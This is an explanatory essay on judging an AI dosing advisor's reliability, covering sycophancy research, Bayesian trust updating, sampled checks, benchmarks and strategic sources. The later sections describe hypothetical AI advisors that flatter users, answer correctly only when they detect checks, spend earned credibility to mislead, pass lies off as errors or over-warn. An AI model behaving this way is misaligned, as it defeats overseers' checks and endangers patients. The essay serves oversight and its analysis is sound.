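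Sycophancy can mislead without a single false statement. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who tells an AI her hypothesis and receives examples chosen to fit it. If she thinks the examples are a fair sample, each one makes her more confident. But because the AI chose them to fit her hypothesis, they give her no new evidence about whether it is true. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief in each hypothesis across many such users stays the same after the first example. Each user becomes surer of the hypothesis she started with, but the group gets no closer to the truth.

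In one experiment, 557 people did a version of a classic puzzle in which they saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people first guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. After each guess, an AI gave another example that followed the true rule. Depending on the group, it chose examples that fitted the participant's guess, examples that broke it, or random even numbers. Another group used an ordinary chatbot with no instructions about how to choose examples.

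| How the AI chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Five times as many people found the rule when they were given random examples. More people in that group gave no final confidence rating, which could distort the last column, but the differences are large. Confidence fell even though some people had found the rule, but most had not, so greater doubt was usually justified.

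The puzzle is abstract and had no stakes, but the reviewer could easily create the same situation by asking the advisor for evidence that a change is safe. It may list ten real test cases in which the dose is correct. She would learn more from cases chosen without regard to what she hoped to find.

Stating an opinion first can also change the answer. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which models from seven families agreed with a wrong answer 64% of the time on average when the user simply said they believed it. If the reviewer writes "I think this change is safe, do you agree?", a "yes" is weak evidence that the change is safe.

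### When implausibility still justifies distrust

An absurd-sounding claim can still be a good reason to distrust the advisor. Suppose the advisor approves a change that would give newborns an adult dose, and the reviewer puts the chance that this is safe at 1%. By Bovens and Hartmann's formulas, with *a* at 0.5, her trust in the advisor falls from 0.6 to 0.03, and the chance that the change is safe rises only to 4%. Her confidence that the dose is unsafe comes from well-established medicine and is almost as good as knowing the answer, so she has strong reason to distrust the advisor on doses for newborns.

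Mild surprises are much weaker evidence. A claim she thinks is 40% likely lowers her trust only from 0.6 to 0.55. Ten such claims would lower it to 0.14, but only if her doubts about them are independent. If all ten conflict with one mistaken belief she holds, they should count as little more than one. In *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, Merdes (2018) reports that the method can do better than a fixed guess about reliability if the hearer's background knowledge is accurate enough, but fails systematically in less favorable conditions.

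When her background beliefs are wrong, judging by plausibility can mislead her about which advisor to trust. Suppose she remembers a maximum dose from a guideline that has since changed. An advisor that follows the new guideline will contradict her more often than one that follows the old one, so she will trust the better advisor less. Her distrust may be reasonable given what she knows, but it isn't warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because the advisor's failings did not cause it.

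It also matters whether she has told the advisor what she thinks. Suppose she is 90% confident that a change is safe, tells the advisor that it probably is, and expects an unreliable advisor to agree with her 95% of the time. If the advisor agrees, her trust should fall from 0.6 to 0.59. If it answers "unsafe", her trust should rise to 0.75, and her estimate of the chance that the change is unsafe should rise to about 78%. Under the coin-toss assumption, the same answer cut her trust to 0.23 and left the risk at 31%. An implausible answer is therefore a reason for distrust only if an unreliable advisor is more likely to give it than a reliable one, and an unreliable advisor that tends to agree with its users would rarely contradict them.

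## Judging the advisor by its checked record

A reviewer who judges an advisor by plausibility can only measure it against her own opinions. If she later learns which changes were safe, she can instead count how often the advisor was right. Von Sydow and colleagues illustrate this outcome-based updating with a pregnancy test. People who compare test results with actual pregnancies can work out how often the test detects a pregnancy, how often it correctly rules one out, and how much to trust each result. Ruth did much the same when she ran her advisor on past changes.

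### Building the record

A hospital could build a record for its dosing advisor in five steps:

1. Decide which claim the record covers and what would make it false. "This change is safe" might mean that no patient's dose ends up more than 5% away from the correct one. Errors that could kill someone need a separate count.
2. Draw past changes at random from the kind the advisor will face, leaving out any that its developer may have used in training.
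3. Ask the advisor about them exactly as reviewers will, without revealing what happened, and compare its answers with what the hospital has since established.
4. Estimate the error rate and the range of rates that the results leave plausible.
5. Test again whenever the advisor, the dosing software or the mix of changes is different.

Serious errors need their own count because an average can hide them. In an average error rate, approving a slightly wrong vitamin dose counts the same as approving a tenfold overdose of morphine. The same problem arises with AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as changing a booking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) combines several measures into one reliability score for agents but leaves out safety, because an agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe the other 1%.

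The answers used to score an advisor also need checking. One test Rabanser and colleagues used simulates airline customer service, and earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks. On the other 26, the agents' accuracy was significantly higher and their stated confidence matched their results better. A faulty answer key makes a system that is confident and right look overconfident. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes a similar fault in coding tests, some of which accept one particular fix and can reject other correct ones. A hospital is more likely to make the opposite mistake and record a change as safe only because nobody reported a problem.

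### What a sample can establish

Suppose the advisor is right on *s* of *n* checked cases, and that beforehand the reviewer considered every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely (a "uniform prior"). Bayes' rule then gives:

estimated accuracy = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

If 95 of 100 checked answers were right, the advisor's estimated accuracy is 96/102, or about 94%. Its true accuracy has a 95% chance of lying between roughly 89% and 98%. The formula adds one right answer and one wrong one to the actual count, which changes the estimate little after 100 checks but a good deal after five. If all five of five checked answers were right, the estimate is 86% rather than 100%.

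She calculated the risk in a passed change from the share of safe changes the advisor passes, 98%, and the share of unsafe changes it passes, 30%. She needs these two figures more than overall accuracy. If a tenth of changes are unsafe, a random sample of 100 contains only about ten unsafe ones. If the advisor passes three of those ten, the true share of unsafe changes it passes could easily be anything from 11% to 61%. An answer of "safe" would then have a likelihood ratio between 1.6 and 9, so she would hardly know whether the answer was useful.

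She can narrow these ranges by sampling safe and unsafe changes separately. If the advisor passes 30 out of 100 changes known to be unsafe, its pass rate for unsafe changes is plausibly between 22% and 40%, and the likelihood ratio between about 2.5 and 4.5. Because she chose the share of unsafe changes in this sample, she has to take the real share, here 10%, from the hospital's ordinary records.

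Rare errors are much harder to rule out. Suppose she checks 300 answers and finds no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of a clean run of *n* checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that the run leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a set of checks finds no serious errors, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about three divided by the number of checks. After 300 clean checks, the rate could still be as high as 1%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean checks. A hospital that makes 1,000 changes a year would need 30 years to reach that number, and the developer would have replaced the advisor many times by then. If one of the 300 checks finds a serious error, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

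The rule also assumes that the checks are independent. Three hundred nearly identical changes to one drug's rounding rule would provide little more evidence than one. A hospital can therefore learn from its own records whether an advisor often makes ordinary mistakes, but not whether fatal mistakes are rare enough. It needs some other protection against fatal mistakes, such as a maximum dose the software cannot exceed.

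### Which past cases count

Suppose 90 of the 100 checked changes were routine and ten concerned premature babies, and the advisor was right about all the routine ones and half of the others. Its overall accuracy would be 95%, but a reviewer looking at a new change for premature babies should care much more about its 50% accuracy on those changes. The overall figure also depends on the mix. If changes for premature babies made up 30% of the total, the same advisor would be right 85% of the time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reports that comparisons between AI agents also depend on which tasks are sampled and how hard they are.

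The reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate reliability. It is hard to choose because every case belongs to many classes. The new change might involve premature babies, antibiotics, a particular programmer and a Friday afternoon. A narrower class resembles the present case more closely but contains fewer examples. If the advisor was right in five of ten past cases involving premature babies, its accuracy for such cases could be anywhere from 23% to 77%.

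Philosophers call a version of this the generality problem, and usually treat it as a problem for reliabilism, the view that justification depends on the reliability of a process. Bishop (2009) argues that it also affects anyone who consciously reasons from a method's known reliability, because each use of the method belongs to indefinitely many types of reasoning. A reviewer who cites the advisor's record to defend a decision must therefore also defend her choice of class.

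In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) considers the problem for people who believe an AI system's output without being able to check it. He argues that counting every possible input would make almost any such system unreliable. One image-recognition system identified vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but was wrong about 97% of possible positions. It mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplow and a motor scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute. Yet similar systems do well on the inputs they usually get, and Buijsman thinks people can clearly form justified beliefs using them.

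Buijsman would judge the system's reliability only on cases that resemble the present one in both content and input. If the system answers "hammer", the cases with similar content are those where it answered "hammer" or should have. Inputs are similar if they differ from the present one only in modest and plausible ways. For example, one program that guessed people's gender from photographs was right about 99% of the time for white men but only 65% for the group it handled worst. On Buijsman's account, someone could be justified in believing its answer about a white man but not its answer about a Black woman. He adds that the reliability must not be accidental, which for an AI system roughly means that it results from training on similar cases.

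Jack Lyons objected to measuring reliability over a narrow range. Someone who always adds two numbers when asked to multiply them will get 2 × 2 right, and if the range contained only that problem, the method would look perfect. Buijsman replies that the range must have a reasonable size, and that nobody may choose it by looking at where the method succeeds. The same rule applies to the reviewer. If an advisor is right 95% of the time on every kind of question, and she sorts 200 of its answers into 20 groups of ten, about 12 groups will show a perfect score and one or two will show 80% or worse, all by chance, so she would see strengths and weaknesses that do not exist.

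James Beebe proposed a more systematic approach, dividing a process by every factor that affects how often it is right until no such factor remains. In *Is there a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, Dutant and Olsson prove that this either gives no definite answer or divides the cases until each class contains only true beliefs or only false ones. In the second case, "reliable" just means "true", so nobody can use it to judge a new answer.

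David Henderson and Terry Horgan object to local reliability with the example of Fortuna, who saw her first barn yesterday and noticed that it was yellow. She now takes every yellow building for a barn. By chance, she is in a region full of barn-like façades where all the yellow buildings are real barns, so she is always right. Buijsman agrees that her beliefs are unjustified, because justification requires that reliability not be accidental, but he leaves a full account of "accidental" for later work. Another character, Athena, has long experience of real barns and is fooled by the façades. Henderson and Horgan think her beliefs are justified. Buijsman accepts that they are not justified if the region is large and varied enough, though she may be blameless.

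Peter Graham also defends a kind of local reliability, but he would measure it in "normal circumstances", meaning those in which the process acquired its function. Buijsman thinks this works better for perception than for AI. A system's training data may leave out normal cases, as it did for the gender program, and its designers may expect it to do more or less than it can.

He doesn't say exactly how similar the cases must be, and probably no formula could specify it. An overseer can manage without one if she chooses the groups for medical or technical reasons before seeing the scores. For example, doses for premature babies should have their own group because they depend on different rules from adult doses. There is no such reason to group cases that came up on Friday afternoons. If an important group has only ten checked cases, the overseer should check more cases from that group.

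### Right once and right every time

An advisor that is right on 90% of cases might always fail on the same tenth of them, or it might have a one-in-ten chance of failing on any case. A reviewer cannot tell which is true from a record with one answer per case. If the advisor always fails on the same cases, she may be able to learn which ones to take to another advisor, but if it can fail on any case, she has no particular cases to avoid, and it may get a case wrong that it got right before.

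Rabanser and colleagues measure this by giving a system the same task several times. If it succeeds in a share *p* of the attempts, its consistency on that task is:

(2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A system with a 90% chance of success on every task would score 0.64. Fifteen models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 attempted each task five times. Accuracy improved much more over that period than overall reliability, which improved only slightly. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every attempt, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. However, the study covered only two sets of tasks, and its overall reliability score depends on how the researchers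 chose to combine the measures.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on questions most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The exam has 544 questions, in groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions.

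Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had gotten wrong at least once in four tries, so its error rates reflect known weaknesses rather than everyday use. The drop from single tries to consistent success is more informative for an overseer, because every model that scored well on single tries scored lower when it had to repeat the result. She can check for the same drop by giving the advisor some of her test cases several times, in different words. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is a reason to keep separate records for different kinds of input. For example, an advisor that reads scanned dosing charts should be tested on scans as well as on typed text.

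### Published scores and the work itself

Few organizations have hundreds of checked cases of their own, so many will look instead at a developer's published scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that benchmarks often fail to predict performance in real use. One reason is that the test questions may have been in a model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorized answers. The hospital's own past changes are safer test material, provided it has never published them or shared them with the developer.

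A benchmark's definition of success may also be looser than the user's. SWE-bench Verified gives AI systems real problems from open-source software projects and checks their code with automated tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, which evaluates AI systems, maintainers of such projects judged AI-written changes as they would a colleague's. Even after allowing for inconsistency in their judgments, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes.

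If that proportion held generally, a system that solved 60% of the problems according to the tests would have produced acceptable code for only about 30%. METR does not regard this as a fundamental limit on what AI can do. The systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would. But the finding is a good reason to decide what counts as an error before testing, because a record of passing tests can greatly overstate how often the code is fit to use.

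Even a well-made benchmark may test something slightly different from the product people use. Developers and researchers usually test models through an API, which lets programs send questions to a model directly. Most users type into a chat window, where the company adds its own instructions and other software. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions both ways to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On nine benchmarks, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. Repeated answers to the same question also agreed more often through the API (96.9% of comparisons) than through the chat window (94.8%).

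GPT 5.4 Thinking's accuracy differed by 4.6 points between the API and the chat window, about the same as the average difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API. The rankings changed too. On one test of common-sense language understanding, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by five points through the API but came slightly behind it in the chat window. Across the benchmarks, the two sets of rankings had an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. A buyer who chose the system with the highest API score could therefore get a worse chatbot.

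Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chat results through the API by copying publicly circulated versions of the companies' instructions and varying the available settings, but this did not reliably close the gap. They also couldn't confirm that the companies ran exactly the same model in both places, which makes the cause harder to identify. Whatever the cause, the published score describes something other than the system on the overseer's screen, so she should test the advisor through the same interface, and with the same form of question, that her staff will use.

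### When the past stops being a guide

A record from the right product and the right cases can still go out of date. Buijsman describes "concept drift", in which the world changes but the system does not. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, AI systems predicted product demand accurately and flagged sudden purchases of garden equipment as possible fraud. Then people everywhere began buying hand gel, face masks and garden equipment, and the old patterns no longer held. A dosing advisor could go wrong in the same way if the hospital opened a ward for newborns or adopted new guidelines for kidney patients.

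The advisor may also change while the hospital stays the same. Suppose the old version was right in 270 of Ruth's 300 checks, and the updated version is right on 14 of the 20 changes she tests. If she combines the results, her estimate of the advisor's accuracy falls only to about 89%. From the new results alone, it is 68%, with a plausible range of about 48% to 85%. Twenty checks are too few to measure the new version well, but they are enough to cause concern, because a version that was still 90% accurate would do this badly only about 1% of the time. She should rely mainly on the new results and collect more of them. The old record is still some evidence about the new version, but how much depends on what the developer changed, which the developer may not disclose.

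Selective checking can distort an advisor's record. Suppose the dosing hospital investigates every change that the advisor calls unsafe and puts the rest into use unchecked. With the original figures, it will find that 70 of the 88 "unsafe" answers were right. But this check doesn't cover the 912 changes the advisor passed, 30 of which were unsafe. If nurses later notice odd doses from only ten of those 30, the hospital will record an error rate of 1.1% for passed changes, a third of the true rate of 3.3%.

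Checking only the answers that look suspicious has a similar effect, because the most dangerous mistakes may look ordinary. She can correct for this by thoroughly examining a random sample of the passed changes. In a sample of 300, she could expect to find about ten unsafe ones. Random sampling still relies on the advisor behaving the same way whether or not anyone will check, which a source with a motive to mislead may not do.

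Some answers can't be checked for years, or at all. Von Sydow and colleagues point out that outcome-based updating assumes completely reliable outcomes, so strictly speaking it does not apply where outcomes are less reliable. Even an outcome like pregnancy has to be inferred from other observations. Von Sydow and colleagues accept, however, that distinguishing an untested report from a later, well-established outcome still makes practical sense.

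The hospital's verdicts on past changes need to be much more reliable than the advisor, and they should not share its mistakes. If the verdicts are wrong 2% of the time at random, a perfect advisor will score 98%, which is a small and predictable distortion. The problem is worse if the hospital and the advisor both judged changes by whether the code matched its specification. When the specification is wrong, both will call matching code safe, and the advisor's mistake will count as a success. Magnus's warning about testing chatbots on familiar questions also applies, because an advisor may do well only on the questions that people can check.

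### Learning from mistakes

People rarely keep a count like this. More often they form an impression by watching an advisor for a while, and seeing a mistake can change that impression sharply. The formula for estimated accuracy shows how large the change should be. After 95 right answers out of 100, one more right answer raises the estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while a wrong one lowers it by about 0.9 points. It then takes 16 right answers in a row to recover the loss. It is therefore reasonable to lose trust in a good advisor faster than one gains it, because its mistakes are rare and so more informative than its successes.

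In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, some participants abandoned a model for a less accurate human forecaster. They seem to have compared the model with perfection, when the useful comparison was with the human forecaster. Before a hospital drops its advisor after one bad approval, it should ask how many unsafe changes its reviewers would approve without it.

The kind of mistake does matter. Suppose the hospital has checked 1,000 answers and only the last contains a serious error. The estimate of overall accuracy hardly changes, but the estimated rate of serious errors doubles, from about 0.1% to 0.2%. The cause of the error may matter more than the number of errors. If the advisor confused milligrams with micrograms, the reviewer has reason to doubt it on every change that involves small units, and should recheck those changes before relying on it for them again. The mistake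 doesn't give her the same reason to doubt it on other changes.

First impressions should have no special weight if the advisor and the kind of case stay the same, since the formula gives the same result whatever order the answers come in. An advisor whose first answer is wrong needs 31 right answers after it to reach an estimate of 94%, while one with no errors needs 15. The difference of 16 answers is the same as for an error at the end of a long record. But a person who stops consulting an advisor after an early mistake will never see the 31 right answers. If she keeps asking it and compares its answers with later outcomes, without acting on them, she can discover that her distrust was unwarranted. An overly favorable impression can also persist if it leads her to stop checking.

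Immediate feedback did not fully prevent that among the people who used Shaw and Nave's faulty chatbot. People may also trust an advisor in cases where its record gives them no reason to. Buijsman notes that a simple model can predict house prices better than people for the types of house it was trained on, but worse for other types. He cites experiments from 2021 in which users who did not know how AI works relied on the model more for those other types. Perhaps they felt less sure of their own judgment about those houses, but the model's predictions were worse there too.

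## When the advisor may have a motive to mislead

An incompetent advisor that misreads drug doses for premature babies will do so whether or not the hospital will find out, so a random sample of its answers shows roughly how often it fails. A strategic advisor chooses what to say for its effect, and may be honest only when honesty helps it get what it wants. If it can tell which answers people will check, the sample will show only how it behaves when it expects to be checked.

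An advisor's competence and honesty vary independently. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, give the example of a carpenter who knows a lot about wood but recommends it for jobs it doesn't suit because she has a surplus to sell. A client who tested her knowledge of wood would find that she is an expert but wouldn't learn about the surplus.

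An AI advisor has a motive to mislead if its training rewarded some answers for reasons other than their truth, or if the company behind it profits from certain answers and has shaped it to give them. The advisor doesn't need to have feelings or plans.

### A hundred clean checks

Suppose the dosing reviewer considers three possibilities about a new advisor. She thinks it 70% likely that the advisor is good and gives the right answer 99% of the time, 25% likely that it is poor and gives the right answer 90% of the time, and 5% likely that it is strategic and always right when someone checks. These numbers are invented, like the others in her case. She then checks 100 answers and finds no mistakes. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a clean run:

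- good: 0.70 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.256
- poor: 0.25 × 0.90¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000007
- strategic: 0.05 × 1¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

Dividing each result by their total gives the new probabilities. The same method works for shorter and longer runs:

| | Before checking | After 10 clean checks | After 100 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 70% | 82% | 84% | 41% |
| Poor | 25% | 11% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Strategic | 5% | 6% | 16% | 59% |

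A perfect record on the 100 checks nearly rules out a poor advisor, but it triples the probability of a strategic one. Ruling out the poor advisor would by itself raise that probability from 5% to 6.7%. The rest of the increase arises because a strategic advisor is certain to get through the checks without an error, while a good one has only a 37% chance. A strategic advisor is therefore 2.7 times as likely as a good one to produce a perfect record.

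After the 100 checks, her risk is lower on some questions and higher on others. On questions that she checks, the chance of a wrong answer has fallen from 3.2% to 0.8%. But suppose a strategic advisor would always mislead her on a certain kind of question that nobody will ever check. On those questions, the chance of a wrong answer has risen from about 8% to about 17%.

A single mistake would have reversed the result, because the strategic advisor in the example never errs when someone checks. But a more careful strategic advisor could err occasionally on purpose. If it copied the good advisor's error rate exactly, every record would be equally likely from either of them, and no number of checks could tell them apart. The probability that the advisor is strategic would settle at 6.7%.

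Checks work against a strategic advisor that can't recognize them. Suppose such an advisor would mislead the reviewer on 5% of answers and is otherwise always right. If it never knows which answers she will check, 100 clean checks cut the probability that she has such an advisor from 5% to about 0.1%. If it spots half of the checks and answers those correctly, the probability falls only to 1.5%. Secrecy helps much less when the lies are rare. An advisor that misled her on one answer in 1,000 would probably pass 100 secret checks, and passing them would raise the probability that she has such an advisor from 5% to 15%.

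It therefore matters whether AI systems can recognize tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often than before. Tests tend to be tidier than ordinary work and have one clear right answer, so a system could learn the difference without anyone intending it. Recognizing a test doesn't imply a motive to behave differently outside it, but it removes the main obstacle for a system that has such a motive.

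### How much an interested source can convey

An advisor with a known bias can still be useful, but only for rough answers. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. The two want somewhat different things, and each knows what the other wants. Economists call this setting "cheap talk" because sending a message, true or false, doesn't in itself change either side's payoff.

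Suppose a change to the dosing software needs between 0 and 100 minutes of testing, with every figure equally likely, and only the advisor knows the right one. The reviewer wants to test for exactly as long as the change needs, but the advisor does best if she spends 10 minutes less, perhaps because its training rewarded quick approvals. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the time she spends and the time that side prefers.

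If she believed exact figures, the advisor would report 60 minutes whenever the truth was 70. If she added 10 minutes to every report to correct for this, the advisor would do better to subtract 20. Exact figures therefore can't stay reliable, but two broad answers can. If the advisor answers "under 70", she spends 35 minutes, the middle of that range, and if it answers "over 70", she spends 85. When the truth is 80, the advisor would like her to spend 70, which is much closer to 85 than to 35, so the true answer serves it best. The two answers suit it equally well only when the truth is exactly 70.

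With the scale running from 0 to 1 and a bias of *b*, the advisor can convey at most *N* categories, where *N* is the largest whole number for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

A bias of 10 minutes (b = 0.1) allows two categories, and a bias of one minute allows seven. At 25 minutes or more, only one category is left, so the reviewer learns nothing. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that, under certain assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

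In Sobel and Crawford's model, the receiver is fully strategic and corrects for any bias in the message. As Ottaviani and Squintani (2015) explain, this means the receiver can't be deceived in equilibrium and loses only detail. They also study what happens when some of the audience is naive. Experiments on advice-taking suggest that many people who consult an AI are closer to this naive audience than to the strategic receiver.

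Other models let the receiver verify what she hears. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an older approach in which senders can withhold facts but can't misstate them. The reviewer is closer to the second case when the advisor quotes a guideline she can open. She can then treat a missing fact as a bad sign, since the advisor would have had good reason to include it if it were favorable.

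Checking each statement is not a complete defense, because a source can deceive without lying. The advisor might report truthfully that a change passed all 40 of its tests and leave out that none of them involved a premature baby. *Lying and deception in games* defines deception as sending a message that leaves the hearer's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. Lies also need not deceive, since, as Eilat and Neeman (2023) point out, a receiver who doesn't believe the sender cannot be deceived. A reviewer who ignored the advisor completely would be safe from deception but would lose its useful answers.

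### Credibility as something to spend

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers a hearer who doesn't know a source's motives and can learn about them only from what the source does. A source becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, so even a hostile source may benefit from being honest for a while. The theory also describes when a source benefits from exploiting its reputation to mislead the hearer.

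A simplified version of the reasoning shows why small matters can be a poor guide to large ones. Let *g* be what the source would gain from misleading the hearer now, *q* the chance that she finds out, and *V* what its credibility is worth to it in the future. If discovery would cost it all of that credibility, misleading her pays when:

g > qV

If *V* is 100 and *q* is one half, the source misleads only when it would gain more than 50 by doing so. The reviewer could check hundreds of small changes, find every answer right, and then approve a large change because of that record, even though the record is no evidence that the source is honest about large changes. The source also has less to lose near the end of a relationship, when *V* is small.

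A dishonest advisor can pass off lies as honest mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to sources whose information is unreliable, such as insiders and financial gurus. The public can't be sure whether a bad forecast was a lie or bad luck, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without being fully found out. Suppose an honest advisor is wrong 10% of the time and a manipulative one 20%. Each discovered error only doubles the odds that the advisor is manipulative, and about six correct answers return the odds to where they were.

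In both models, good advisors always tell the truth. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that suspicion can lead a good advisor to lie. In the model, a decision maker must judge which of two equally likely states is true. A good advisor shares the decision maker's aims, while a bad one always favors the same action. In the last round, when reputation no longer matters, a good advisor reports what it has observed and a bad one gives the answer that supports its favored action.

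Suppose a dosing advisor might be biased toward answering "safe". Half of the changes are safe, the advisor's own information is right 90% of the time, and there is an 80% chance that the advisor is unbiased. Under the model, an answer of "unsafe" lowers the chance that the change is safe from 50% to 10%, just as it would if the advisor were known to be unbiased. An answer of "safe" raises it to only 77%, compared with 90% for an advisor known to be unbiased. A reviewer who suspects a bias in a known direction therefore has no reason to discount answers that go against it.

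In the earlier round, however, the suspicion gives a good advisor a reason to lie. Saying "unsafe" always improves its reputation and saying "safe" always damages it, even if the answer later proves right. A good advisor that wants people to listen to it later may therefore call a safe change unsafe. If it cares enough about its reputation, its answers convey nothing. Morris weighs this loss against two benefits of watching an advisor's conduct. A bad advisor gives less biased advice when its reputation is at stake, and the decision maker may learn whether the advisor is good or bad. Any of the three effects can outweigh the others.

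An AI developer could produce the same loss through training. If hospitals complained about every suspicious approval and never about a needless warning, the developer might train the advisor to warn more often. If its rate of answering "unsafe" then rose from 70% to 80% for unsafe changes and from 2% to 20% for safe ones, the likelihood ratio of its warnings would fall from 35 to 4.

### How well these models fit an AI

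Economists built these models to describe people, and some of the assumptions fit AI systems better than others. Cheap talk fits well, since giving a false answer is no harder for an AI advisor than giving a true one unless its training made it so. But the models also assume that the receiver knows the source's bias, which is less realistic for AI because the bias can run in several directions. Sycophancy pushes an advisor's answers toward the reviewer's opinion, a vendor's commercial interest may push them toward the vendor's products, and training that rewards looking right pushes them toward whatever seems finished. Someone who doesn't know the direction of a bias can't adjust the answer to offset it.

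Sobel's account, in which a source builds credibility and later exploits it, seems to require a source that persists and remembers. Many AI advisors start each conversation afresh, so they can't build credibility in one conversation to exploit in another. The account better fits an agent that works on one project for days. It fits the company that sells the advisor better still, because the company can build trust over years and later change what the advisor recommends.

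But a system without memory could show the same pattern of answers if training has made it more careful when a question looks like a test. Training could do this if the developer mostly catches and corrects bad answers in situations that look like tests. The three-hypothesis calculation would apply to that system too, because it depends only on how the advisor answers when someone checks and when nobody does.

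### Allowing for motives

People already adjust for a speaker's motives, and psychologists have tried to work out what the right adjustment would be. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, assume that a speaker chooses what to say by weighing two rewards:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ measures the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for purely selfish to 1 for purely altruistic. The speaker tends to choose statements that would lead a trusting listener to actions with a high joint reward. A vigilant listener infers from the recommendation how good the option probably is for her. If the speaker earns a commission, his recommendation is weaker evidence that the option is good, because he might have made it even if the option was bad. In simulations, a listener gave no weight to advice from a speaker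 she thought entirely selfish, but believed a speaker she thought altruistic whether or not he stood to gain.

A first experiment with 77 people supported the model's main predictions. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) reports two larger ones. In the first of these, 626 people judged recommendations for a credit card, a house or a medical prescription. The credit-card advice came from a stranger, a neighbor, a close friend or a romantic partner, who would earn a referral bonus of $0 to $1,000. Bigger bonuses made people more skeptical, but less so when they thought the advisor cared about them. The model's predictions correlated with average judgments at 0.94 to 0.99, but a crude rule that subtracted the size of the incentive from the speaker's benevolence did about as well.

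The second experiment, with 555 people, tested the model against the crude rule by having the speaker and listener share the reward, for instance by splitting the bonus equally. Bigger bonuses now increased trust, as only the model had predicted. The researchers had left out 83 people who didn't understand that the rewards were shared, so the result applies to people who understand the arrangement.

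By the same reasoning, the hospital should check the vendor's financial incentives. If the vendor earns a fee for every change that goes live, the reviewer has a reason to discount the advisor's answer of "safe". If the vendor must pay for the harm that wrong approvals cause, she has some reason to trust that answer, however large the sums. These incentives affect the advisor only through the vendor's choices about training and instructions, so they are weaker evidence about an AI's answers than about a salesperson's.

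Watson and Morgan (2024), in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, found that a competitive incentive favored dishonest advice and also reduced its influence. But people may discount such advice only modestly. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* that people in the original version of one such task moved 34% of the way toward another player's deliberate advice, compared with 37% toward an answer they had secretly observed.

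Wu and colleagues also describe how an advisor with no motive of its own can mislead. An AI advisor often draws on material that other people wrote to influence readers, and it may fail to allow for their motives. In the credit-card scenarios and others like them, the judgments of four leading AI models of the time correlated between 0.79 and 0.91 with the rational model's predictions, which were based on the AI models' own ratings of each speaker. On 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, the correlations for the three AI models tested were below 0.2. Reminding them to consider the channel's intentions and incentives usually helped, but no correlation exceeded about 0.31. Those AI models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Still, a reviewer who asks an advisor to compare infusion pumps should find out whether it relied on the manufacturers' own brochures.

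### What AI systems have done

AI systems can persuade people of falsehoods when someone tells them to. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question and paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, which was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for persuading successfully. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Participants knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

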